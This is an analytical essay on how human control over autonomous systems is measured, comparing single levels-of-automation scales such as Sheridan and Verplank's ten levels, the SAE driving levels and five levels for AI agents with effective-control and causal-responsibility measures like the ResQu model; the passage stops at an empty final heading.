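# Measuring human control over autonomous systems: one scale or several dimensions

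## What it means to measure human control

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out at least some of its actions without a person directing each one. A missile that homes in on a target, a car that steers itself, a robotic wheelchair and a software agent that answers email all fit that description to some degree. Engineers, regulators and armed forces want to know how much control people keep over such systems. Human control has usually been measured by placing each system on a single scale from manual operation to full automation. This assumes that every increase in automation reduces human control.

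In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) traces the idea of a single scale, on which more automation means less human control, to a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. He rejects the idea because he thinks a well-designed system can combine high automation with strong human control. The disagreement is partly about machines, but a fair amount of it comes from people meaning different things by "control" and "autonomy".

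### Control, automation and autonomy

Human control is people's power to determine what a system does. They can have it by operating the system, supervising it or being able to stop it, or by having designed it or set its rules. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared US policy on weapons and on cars and found both kinds, direct and indirect. A driver has direct control, as does an operator ready to press a stop button. Indirect control, which they also call control-by-design, comes from testing a system until its behaviour is predictable, or from deciding in advance how a car should act when it cannot avoid a crash.

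Automation means giving a machine a function that a person used to carry out. The machine need not respond to circumstances. Goodrich et al. describe a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time, however easily the bread burns. A toaster that sensed how brown the bread was and stopped accordingly would have a little autonomy.

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a system selects and carries out actions without human input at the time. The phrase "at the time" matters because someone who programmed a delivery robot's route yesterday gives it no input today, yet she has determined where it goes. Most researchers use a simpler definition. Kim, Anthis and Sebo observe in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers in that field usually discuss autonomy only as the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention.

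Autonomy also differs from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, meaning how well it performs on tests. For example, a designer could require a very capable agent to ask permission at every step but let a poor one run unattended.

A single system can also have different levels of autonomy for different functions. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast precision-guided munitions, which move and trigger on their own but do not choose the target, with the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets through motion detectors but does not move, navigate or fire autonomously. Ranking the two by overall autonomy requires deciding how much weight to give targeting relative to navigation.

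### In, on and out of the loop

The most common way to describe a person's role is by her place in the "loop" that runs from a system's decision to its action. For example, if a program that writes email replies sends each one only after its user approves the text, the user is in the loop. If it sends each reply after a delay unless she cancels, she is on the loop. If it sends replies that she can neither approve nor cancel, she is out of the loop. The OECD's classification of AI systems, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, follows the same pattern and adds a level below these for systems that only make recommendations.

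The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the human in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop, respectively.

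The match is a bit rough. The directive treats supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous ones, so a weapon can be "autonomous" with a human on the loop. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person chose the target, even though the missile does the rest. Such a missile would be hard to classify the same way under Firlej and Taeihagh's typology, which reserves "in the loop" for constant physical control, such as driving a car.

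The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. A simple gun that fires at whatever trips its sensor can be fully autonomous, while an advanced missile that a pilot aims is not.

The definitions above date from January 2023, and their wording may also change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published during that review, complains that people routinely conflate the categories.

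### Nominal, effective and exercised control

A supervisor might oversee a system that announces each action, waits two seconds, and goes ahead unless she presses a veto button. Because she is allowed to veto any action, she has complete nominal control, meaning the control that the design or the rules give her. She is "on the loop", and on the ten-level scale she is at level six, "a restricted time to veto", which would also include a system that waited two hours.

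The operator's effective control is her real ability to change what happens, given the time, information, skill and attention she has. Suppose she needs one second to notice that the system has announced an action and six to judge it, but the system acts before she has finished. She could still press the button every time and shut the system down, which is useful, but she couldn't stop only the bad actions. If some bad actions are so blatant that she can spot them in a second, she has effective control over those but not over the others. Effective control therefore depends on the person, the system and the situation, so nobody can determine it from the machine's specification alone.

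Firlej and Taeihagh raise the same problem with a hypothetical "Weapon B", whose operator can override it but has very little time to do so. They ask whether a human controls such a weapon, and they find no guidance in US policy on when and how an operator should use the override. They find a similar gap in their survey of state car laws. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take over, but didn't specify which driving tasks that person must perform or under what conditions.

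*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest list of what an overseer needs. She must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation and her options (epistemic access), be able to choose a course and follow it through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The paper rules out "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. The two-second supervisor has a working button but cannot learn enough in time to meet the knowledge condition. The condition on intentions seems to belong to good oversight more than to control, because a malicious supervisor with ten minutes per decision would have plenty of control and use it badly.

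Exercised control is what the person actually does, and it is fairly easy to count. The measures Lassiter and Bent list include the human intervention rate. Over N tasks, let hᵢ be 1 if a supervisor approves, reverses or corrects something during task i, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the sum of the hᵢ divided by N.

The same intervention rate can come from opposite situations. A supervisor who has ten minutes, reads everything and agrees with all of it has a veto rate of zero, as does one who has two seconds and never reaches the button in time. A US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons described an operator who approves each recommended strike by reflexively pressing a button. If approvals count as interventions, that operator's intervention rate is 100%, but in the delegation's view, which Firlej and Taeihagh quote, he would be exercising little judgement, if any.

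Nominal control can be read from the manual and exercised control from the logs, but measuring effective control takes an experiment, because it depends on what would have happened if the person had tried to intervene. One way is to feed faults into the system and see which ones the person catches. It is easier to ask people how much control they felt they had. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers who had one. This suggests that people do notice when they lack a meaningful choice, though the control they feel they had is still distinct from the control they actually had.

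### What a number can mean

How much information the numbers on a scale carry depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, Yanco and Drury (2004) rate how critical a robot's task is as low, medium or high, with robot soccer rated low, hospital delivery medium, and urban search and rescue high. The labels don't show whether the step from low to medium is as big as the step from medium to high.

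On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers mean equal differences in the quantity measured, but zero is arbitrary. Celsius temperature is the standard example, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. The share of time a person spends steering a robot is a ratio measure.

The type of scale limits which calculations are meaningful. If a scale only ranks levels of control, an average depends on the numbers chosen to represent those levels. Suppose system X scores "medium" for control over both navigation and targeting, while system Y scores "low" on one and "high" on the other. Coding low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 gives both systems an average of 2. Coding them as 1, 2 and 10 preserves the order, but Y now averages 5.5 while X still averages 2.

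A good measure must also be reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeating the measurement, or giving it to another competent rater, produces about the same result. It is valid if the result tracks what it is supposed to measure. Yanco and Drury raise a reliability problem when they call criticality "highly subjective", and they respond by defining a critical task concretely, as one where failure affects a human life.

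Yanco and Drury's treatment of autonomy shows why validity is a separate matter from agreement between raters. They define a robot's autonomy as the percentage of time it carries out its task on its own, and intervention as the percentage of time a human operator must be controlling it. The Wheelesley robotic wheelchair kept itself centred on the path and avoided obstacles, and its user gave the high-level directions. Yanco and Drury score it at 75% autonomy and 25% intervention. Two raters with the same logs and a firm rule for dividing up the time might well agree on those figures. But the user decides where the wheelchair goes, which is presumably most of what she wants from it, so 25% looks far too low as a measure of her control, even if it may be right as a measure of how much she intervenes.

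### The inverse relation, stated exactly

The disputed claim can now be put precisely. There is one quantity A, machine autonomy, and one quantity C, human control, and C is a strictly decreasing function of A:

C = f(A), where A(s) > A(t) implies C(s) < C(t) for any two systems s and t.

Treating control, C, as a function of autonomy, A, requires that a single quantity capture each of them. It also requires that two systems with equal autonomy leave people with equal control, whatever their interfaces, training or time limits. For example, two supervisors might watch machines that act unless someone objects, identical except that one supervisor has two seconds to object and the other has two minutes. This would be a counterexample if A is the same for both machines and C means effective control.

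The claim concerns only order, so ordinal scales for A and C are enough to state and test it. A claim that each extra unit of autonomy reduces control by the same amount would need at least interval scales.

People who assert the inverse relation may mean any of three things by it, and different evidence counts against each.

Some writers make the inverse relation between autonomy and control true by definition. Yanco and Drury do so openly: their autonomy and intervention percentages sum to 100%, so C = 100 − A for every robot. Observation cannot refute a definition, but a case like the wheelchair can show that the definition lacks validity, because the defined quantity differs from what people mean by control. The definitional reading is most plausible for exercised control at the moment of action. If autonomy is simply the absence of human intervention, more autonomy means less intervention.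 This implies nothing about what a person could do if she tried, or about what the designers settled beforehand.

Others treat the relation as an empirical regularity. They hold that when autonomy and control are measured independently across real systems, control is lower wherever autonomy is higher. One well-established pair of systems in which the more autonomous one is under equal or greater control would refute this strict version. Refuting the looser claim that control tends to fall as autonomy rises would require a representative set of systems that does not show this pattern.

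Evidence is mixed on whether automation reduces human control. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) reports that automation can leave people less aware of the situation, worse at coping when it fails and, over the long run, less skilled. But it also calls the picture of machine agency growing at the expense of human agency "far from complete", partly because automating only the gathering and analysis of information typically improves routine performance without making failures harder to handle. Most of this research measures performance, which is relevant to effective control but is not the same thing.

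On the last reading, the relation is a convenient simplification. A regulator may know of exceptions and keep the single scale anyway, because it is easy to explain and sorts most cases well enough. She should give it up if it leads to worse decisions than an alternative that is about as easy to apply, for example if her rules treat a two-second veto and a two-minute veto alike and most of the accidents happen with the two-second veto.

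These readings are easy to confuse. An engineer can defend the relation as a definition and then rely on it as a fact about design, removing automation from a control room believing that this must give the operators more control, when it may only give them more work.

The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether human control falls as machine autonomy rises when the two are measured independently. The second is whether, if control has several dimensions, the ratings can be combined into one score without making up the weights, or should stay as a profile with one rating per dimension. The third is whether measurement should start from the human side. Firlej and Taeihagh think it should, because they find "autonomy" too vague to regulate by. Advocates of "meaningful human control", meaning enough control for people to remain answerable for what a system does, also start there.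 The single scale usually starts from the machine and treats human control as whatever is left over.

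## One scale: more machine autonomy, less human control

*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation, the best-known scale, to counter the popular view in the 1970s that a system was either automated or not. Intermediate levels let a designer consider how much to automate, not only whether to. It is natural to read each step up the scale as the person handing over a little more control, which is the single-scale model.

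### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount that the pair did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous vehicle. Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of full autonomy without it.

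Suppose such a vehicle has a mechanical arm and must pick up one of twelve objects on the sea floor. The table applies the ten levels to that choice, using the condensed version that most later writers reproduce.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole job |
| 2 | Lists all twelve objects | A choice among twelve, and the arm |
| 3 | Narrows the list to three | A choice among three, and the arm |
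| 4 | Suggests one object | A suggestion she can ignore, and the arm |
| 5 | Grabs the suggested object if she approves | A yes or no |
| 6 | Grabs the object unless she objects within a set time | A veto with a deadline |
| 7 | Grabs an object, then always reports | A report |
| 8 | Grabs an object, and reports if she asks | An answer on request |
| 9 | Grabs an object, and reports only if its program calls for it | Perhaps a report |
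| 10 | Grabs an object and ignores her | Nothing |

Up to level 4 the person works the arm herself. At levels 5 and 6 the computer works it, but she can prevent the grab. From level 7 up she can only find out about it afterwards. So for a single decision, with the same person, equipment and information throughout, human control seems to fall roughly as machine autonomy rises, and this case supports the single-scale model best.

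Sheridan and Verplank limited their scale to "a single elemental decisive step" in the title of their table. Level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over one step, such as choosing which object to grab, perhaps during a dive in which people decided everything else. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers later applied the levels to whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels.

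The condensed version also changed some of the content. The original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for what the person did and what the computer did. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), at its lowest levels the person did everything until the computer carried out the decision, whereas the condensed level 1 gives the computer no part. At level 6, the original has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the condensed version gives the human only "a restricted time to veto".

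### Six levels for driving

The most widely used scale today is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014 as standard J3016, now titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels are:

- **Level 0, no driving automation.** The driver does all the driving, although the car may warn her or brake in an emergency.
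- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The car handles either steering or speed.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** The car handles both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4, high automation.** The car does all the driving under certain conditions, and brings itself to safety if nobody responds.
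- **Level 5, full automation.** The car can do the same wherever a person could drive.

SAE International developed the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes the main changes as a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, in which people away from the car help it. That edition was still current in early 2026, but a revision is under way. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a successor to the joint ISO version, with work starting in August 2023.

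### Five levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale for software agents on the role left to the user. They illustrate it by keeping the agent, its tools and the request the same and changing only the level. In each example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

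At Level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At Level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She can take over any part of it at any time. At Level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks her for advice. She can pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to take over or edit its work directly.

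At Level 4 she is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her consent. At Level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot redirect the work.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without the user's involvement. On this scale, more autonomy therefore means less involvement by definition. Control does not necessarily fall with involvement, because at Level 5 a user who never intervenes still has an off-switch that can end the whole task.

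They also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user helps in the ways typical of Level 4, then Level 3, and so on, until the agent reaches that rate.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim, which is that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. If the evaluator raises T from 70% to 95%, the same agent may drop from Level 5 to Level 3, although what its user can do hasn't changed. A poorly performing agent that gives its user only an off-switch would fail the first run, and the user would have no way to help it in later runs. The test seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which depends only partly on how much control its user has.

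### What the scales are good for

A scale of levels gives people a shared vocabulary. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026), written for general readers of the technology site Engadget, has an SAE level in its headline. That one number gives readers a rough idea of what to expect from a robotaxi, and a twelve-part profile would not fit in a headline.

The vocabulary works only within one scale, though. "Level 2" can mean a car that steers and keeps its speed under supervision, an agent that shares work with its user, or a computer that lists the options, depending on the scale. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses another scale, by Mirsky, and places a group of AI agents at Level 2 because they can carry out well-defined sub-tasks on their own. Those sub-tasks include sending email, managing files and running shell commands (direct instructions to a computer's operating system),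 which is probably more than a reader who knew only the car levels would expect.

Lawmakers and regulators can also use levels as legal thresholds. SAE's standard defines an "automated driving system" as one at Levels 3 to 5. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the US Department of Transportation committed to promoting vehicles with such systems and proposed removing the assumption of a human driver from federal rules. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" for agents, each stating the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and environment. A developer who added a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

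A third use of the scale is to set risk tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts an organisation's AI agents into low, medium and high risk, with stricter safeguards at each higher tier. It adopts the five agent levels, counting Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. It also scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data is. An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or runs at Level 5.

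Under this rule, a Level 5 agent goes into the top tier even if it only does arithmetic inside a sealed test environment. Feng and colleagues, who designed the scale, would probably be less strict, since they list closed environments among the few places where developing Level 5 agents might be justified. The extra strictness may be acceptable in a rule that a busy risk officer can apply in an afternoon. But the twelve extra dimensions show that Liu and colleagues did not think the level was enough on its own, and Feng and colleagues give a reason to agree. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a Level 4 agent can do so only after a user clicks "approve". If a safety test ran both agents without a user, the Level 4 agent would appear harmless, yet in practice the two carry similar risks.

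### Order without distances

All these scales are ordinal at best. Nobody has shown that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 gives up as much control as moving from Level 4 to Level 5, so averages of levels and differences between them have no fixed meaning. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which rates AI systems on seven dimensions with six levels each, lists among its limitations that its averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, neither of which has been established.

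Defenders can reply that a threshold doesn't need distances between levels. Applying a law that covers Level 3 and above only requires knowing which cars are at those levels. Liu and colleagues' risk tiers don't need distances either, although their rule mentions an average. An agent is in the low tier if all its scores are 1 and their average is below 1.5, and in the medium tier if its highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. But the average never affects the result, because it is 1 when every score is 1 and can reach 1.5 only if some score is at least 2. The highest score always determines the tier, so the rule uses only the order of the scores, which is all an ordinal scale provides.

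I think that reply succeeds, as long as the order is right. — Johnson and colleagues doubt that it is.

Their objection is that a system rated as more automated can leave the operator with more control over the outcome, depending on who filters the options. At level 3 of the ten-level scale, the computer shows the operator three of the twelve objects on the sea floor, and if she has no other view of it, she cannot choose any of the other nine. At level 6, the computer announces a choice and she can veto it. If it proposes another object after each veto and gives her plenty of time, she can eventually get any of the twelve.

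This comparison changes both the level of automation and the information the operator has. A defender of the single scale would point out that, with the same information, level 6 still gives her less control than level 3. The order therefore holds only when other things are equal, which they seldom are in real systems.

### Several variables on one scale

The steps of the ten-level scale change different things. The step from level 1 to level 2 changes who proposes the options, and levels 2 to 4 differ only in how many options the computer offers. The step from 4 to 5 changes who acts. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens if the person does nothing, and the step from 6 to 7 removes her veto. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what she learns after the computer acts, which may help her with the next decision but cannot change the current one.

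These variables can change independently. Johnson and colleagues describe a system that gives its operator time to stop an action, as at level 6, but tells her what it did only if she asks, as at level 8, so it has no single place on the scale. Sheridan and Verplank seem to have anticipated this, since a footnote to their table allowed for other combinations.

A single number hides an ambiguity in the word "autonomy". Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A score of six out of ten describes neither property of a machine at level 6. The machine is fully self-sufficient because it can do the whole task, but it has no self-directedness because it works at the person's direction.

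The driving levels have the same problem. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 adds a second control for the car to operate. At Level 3 the car also takes over watching the road, and at Level 4 it takes over dealing with failures. Level 5 changes only where the car can drive. A passenger crossing Phoenix in a Level 4 robotaxi would have no less control if the car could also drive on mountain roads in Norway.

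On Mirsky's scale, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 may even strengthen human control. An agent reaches Level 3 by recognising when a situation is beyond its competence and handing control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* rates its agents at Level 2 because they cannot do this reliably. An owner would presumably have better control over an agent that reliably handed over such situations.

The best defense of the single-scale model is that the variables are usually correlated, so a system that acts without approval also tends to choose its own options and report less. If so, a composite scale would lose little information. Researchers could test this by rating each variable separately across a representative sample of systems. Until they do, the scale's order is a convention about which combinations count as more automated.

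### One system, many functions

One system can have several levels of autonomy. A guided missile, for example, may steer itself but not choose its target. Under SAE's standard, a single vehicle can also offer features at different levels under different conditions. A car might be at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 on the same motorway once the jam clears.

The level also depends on how broadly one defines the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's race for driverless vehicles. These cars were "fully autonomous" at finding their way around a course, but not at going to the shop for groceries. Some entries could follow a road but not cope with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous at the official task but fully autonomous at following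 an empty road.

The obvious remedy is to rate each function separately, as Sheridan and Verplank's phrase "single elemental decisive step" already implied. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later did this in part by applying the levels to four stages of a task. It is a good remedy, but it produces a list of levels, which the single scale was meant to avoid.

A defender of the single scale can still produce one number by taking the highest level on the list. Liu and colleagues do this for groups of agents, which inherit the highest risk tier of any member. This makes sense for risk, since one dangerous agent can do harm through the others. But it is too crude a measure of human control, because a ship whose crew decides everything except the cabin temperature would be rated fully autonomous.

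### Weapons A and B

The hardest problem is that a level describes nominal control, and two systems with the same nominal control can leave people with very different effective control. Firlej and Taeihagh's two hypothetical weapons are an example. With both, a person helps to set the terms for selecting and engaging targets, and the weapon then decides on the specific target. After that, nobody can override Weapon A, while Weapon B's operator can override it only within a very short time.

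On the ten-level scale, Weapon B is at level 6 and Weapon A is at level 7 or above, depending on what it reports. In the three-way scheme, the human is on the loop for B and out of the loop for A. Both classifications clearly separate the weapons, and a law that required a human on the loop would allow B and forbid A.

Now let w be the time between B's announcement and its shot. Let R be the time the operator needs, in a given mistaken engagement, to notice the mistake, judge it and press the button. R varies from case to case. The share of mistakes she can stop is

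P(R ≤ w).

For Weapon A this share is zero, since there is no veto. For Weapon B it approaches zero as w does. Suppose a two-second window lets her stop 5% of mistaken engagements and a two-minute window lets her stop 90%. The scale puts both versions of Weapon B at level 6 and Weapon A at a different level, but the two-second version is far closer to Weapon A in effective control.

Even this calculation overstates the control a veto gives, because it assumes that the operator uses it whenever she recognises a mistake in time. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine that Weapon B, while fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon, starts to engage targets outside the original selection. The enemy's weapon will not stop until it has destroyed its opponent, so the operator may lose the fight if she calls off her own. Firlej and Taeihagh ask what legal, ethical and technical criteria should guide her decision.

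Human control also depends on the limits people set beforehand. If they allow Weapon A to target only incoming missiles in one small area, but allow the two-second Weapon B to target any vehicle in a city, they probably have more control over A.

The 1978 wording works better than dividing level 6 by the length of the veto would. If level 6 requires the computer to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", the weapon with the two-second veto doesn't qualify, and a veto that hardly works no longer counts. Dividing the level by time would separate two seconds from two minutes, but two minutes may be ample for one decision and useless for another.

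The drawback is that the level would then depend on effective control, so the same weapon could qualify with one crew but not another. Someone would have to test the weapon with people, and much of the appeal of a scale of levels is that it seems to make such tests unnecessary.

### Do the driving levels contribute to accidents?

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that the SAE levels have helped cause deaths. They begin with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the crash could have happened only if he had not been paying attention. They count this as one of five fatal Tesla crashes, all involving Level 2 automation.

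Canellas and Haga start their argument from the definition of Level 2. The car controls steering and speed, while the driver supervises, judges when the automation can't handle the situation, and in that case immediately takes over all the driving. They call this "leftover allocation", because engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human, whether or not a human can do it.

Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long. A driver with nothing to do loses track of the situation, and then suddenly has far too much to do when she must take over. The definition includes nothing to help her through the takeover. Because this was known, Canellas and Haga conclude that the crashes were foreseeable and that blaming the driver is not good enough.

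SAE defends the levels as a taxonomy for clear communication. The standard is described in its own text as "not a specification" and imposes no requirements, so it doesn't direct anyone to build a car that relies on a bored supervisor. The definition of Level 2 also states explicitly that the driver must supervise at all times. Sheridan likewise said that he never intended levels of automation as a prescription for design, but he also gave the US categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

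Canellas and Haga make a strong case that Level 2 driving is dangerous without better support for the driver, but their case against the scale itself is weaker. Tesla could have built the same car even if SAE had never published its levels, and they don't compare designers who used the levels with designers who didn't.

However, the scale could plausibly have contributed to the accidents through the law. In many US states at the time, Level 2 was the highest level that manufacturers could put on the road without formal regulation. Under SAE's standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer says it intended. A company whose car can nearly drive itself therefore has a reason to call it Level 2, which avoids the regulation and keeps the driver formally responsible. It would be harder for a company to meet a threshold based on tested effective control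 just by choosing a label.

Specialists disagree about whether to repair such scales or drop them. EE World Online summarised a journal debate in which David Kaber proposed a version of Level 3 with more human involvement, particularly in monitoring, while Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought the whole approach was "approaching a crisis". In their reply, the two drew on twenty years of simulator studies to question whether such models predict performance well enough to guide designers.

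New labels alone may not help drivers much. In *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018) wrote a set of categories for consumers and surveyed people to see whether they understood it better than the six SAE levels. The benefit was mixed. Perhaps their categories could be improved, but part of the confusion probably comes from requiring a person to behave as though she were driving when the car is doing it.

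## One number from behaviour: how much the human changes the outcome

Designers assign levels of automation, so a system's level can stay the same while its operator goes from overruling the machine every day to never overruling it. The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model replaces the assigned level with a number that depends on what the person and the machine actually do, or on what a rational person would do. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018, final version 2020), Douer and Meyer call this number the human's comparative causal responsibility. This number, or "causal share" for short, is the part of the variation in a system's actions that the machine's processing does not account for.

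### From uncertainty to a share

The formula uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If Z is the action taken and p(z) is the probability of each possible action, then

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Conditional entropy, H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once someone knows Y. The causal share compares the two:

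causal share = H(Z | all automation variables) / H(Z).

The automation variables are the data the machine collects, its analysis of them and the action it selects. The share is 0 if these variables completely determine the action taken and 1 if knowing them doesn't help predict it. Douer and Meyer assume that only the person and the machine affect the action taken, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person.

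Suppose a machine recommends approving half of all loan applications, and a reviewer makes the final decision. She follows 90% of its approvals and 90% of its rejections. Half the loans still go through, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and her causal share is about 0.47. If she follows the machine 99% of the time, it is about 0.08. If she ignores the machine and tosses a coin, it is 1.

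The share differs from the override rate, since overruling 10% of recommendations gives 0.47 and overruling 20% gives 0.72. A reviewer who does the opposite of every recommendation decides who gets a loan but scores 0, because her decisions can be predicted perfectly from the machine's output. A reviewer who approves every application also decides who gets a loan, but she has no score, because both entropies are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

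The formula also leaves out indirect control. If a bank's managers set the credit score at which the machine recommends approval, their choice is treated as part of the machine's processing and adds nothing to the measure of human control.

### A weapon operator with the last word

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that finds and classifies objects, some of which are targets and others only look like targets. They model the classification with signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart when their readings overlap. An observer's sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds, in standard deviations. An observer with a sensitivity of 0 can only guess, while one with a sensitivity of 3 seldom confuses them.

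In the main calculation, 20% of the objects are targets. The machine labels each object, and the operator combines that label with her own evidence. For example, she might have a camera image while the machine uses electromagnetic readings. She is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is. When it labels an object a target, she needs less evidence of her own before she fires, and when it doesn't, she needs more. The better the machine, the further apart these two thresholds move, until her evidence is rarely strong enough to change the decision.

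She always has the last word, and can even fire at an object that the machine has rejected. Her causal share nevertheless depends heavily on how good she is compared with the machine:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's causal share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, and both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, and both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
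| More than triple | Close to 0 |

These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes in the same way. If the designers consider a missed target much worse than she does, the machine will label more objects as targets than she would want, and she has good reason to discount its recommendations. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 0.1 if their thresholds are similar, but 0.4 to 0.5 if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten.

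Douer and Meyer conclude that just requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person may have an important role and still contribute very little. They consider some causal responsibility necessary for meaningful human control, so they also use the human's share of that responsibility to measure how meaningful the control is.

### Predicted and measured shares

The weapon's operator was imaginary, but the model's predictions can be compared with what real people do. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students play a quality inspector in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether it was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed a machine's verdict. The less accurate machine classified 69% of items correctly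 and the more accurate one 87%. Douer and Meyer gave the students the same two levels of sensitivity as the machines, meaning the ability to tell intact items from defective ones, by changing how much the lengths of the two kinds overlapped.

The first experiment had 60 students and the second had 30. Every student in the second experiment had low sensitivity and worked with two accurate machines. One of these machines was tuned so strongly to avoid missing defects that it flagged 80% of all items.

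| Experiment | Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | Less accurate | Accurate, but flags too readily | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and average measured shares was 0.98. A correlation this high mostly shows that the model puts the conditions in the right order. The straight line that best fits the six pairs would give a measured share of about 37% where the model predicts zero.

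The model was furthest off when less accurate students worked with the accurate machine. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often, which raised their share to almost four times the prediction in the first experiment. As a result, they also did worse at the task than if they had looked only at the coloured square.

The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares, but depended more on how good the machine seemed than on what the students had contributed. Most of the students were engineering undergraduates doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so the results may not apply to a control room.

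### Credit for noise

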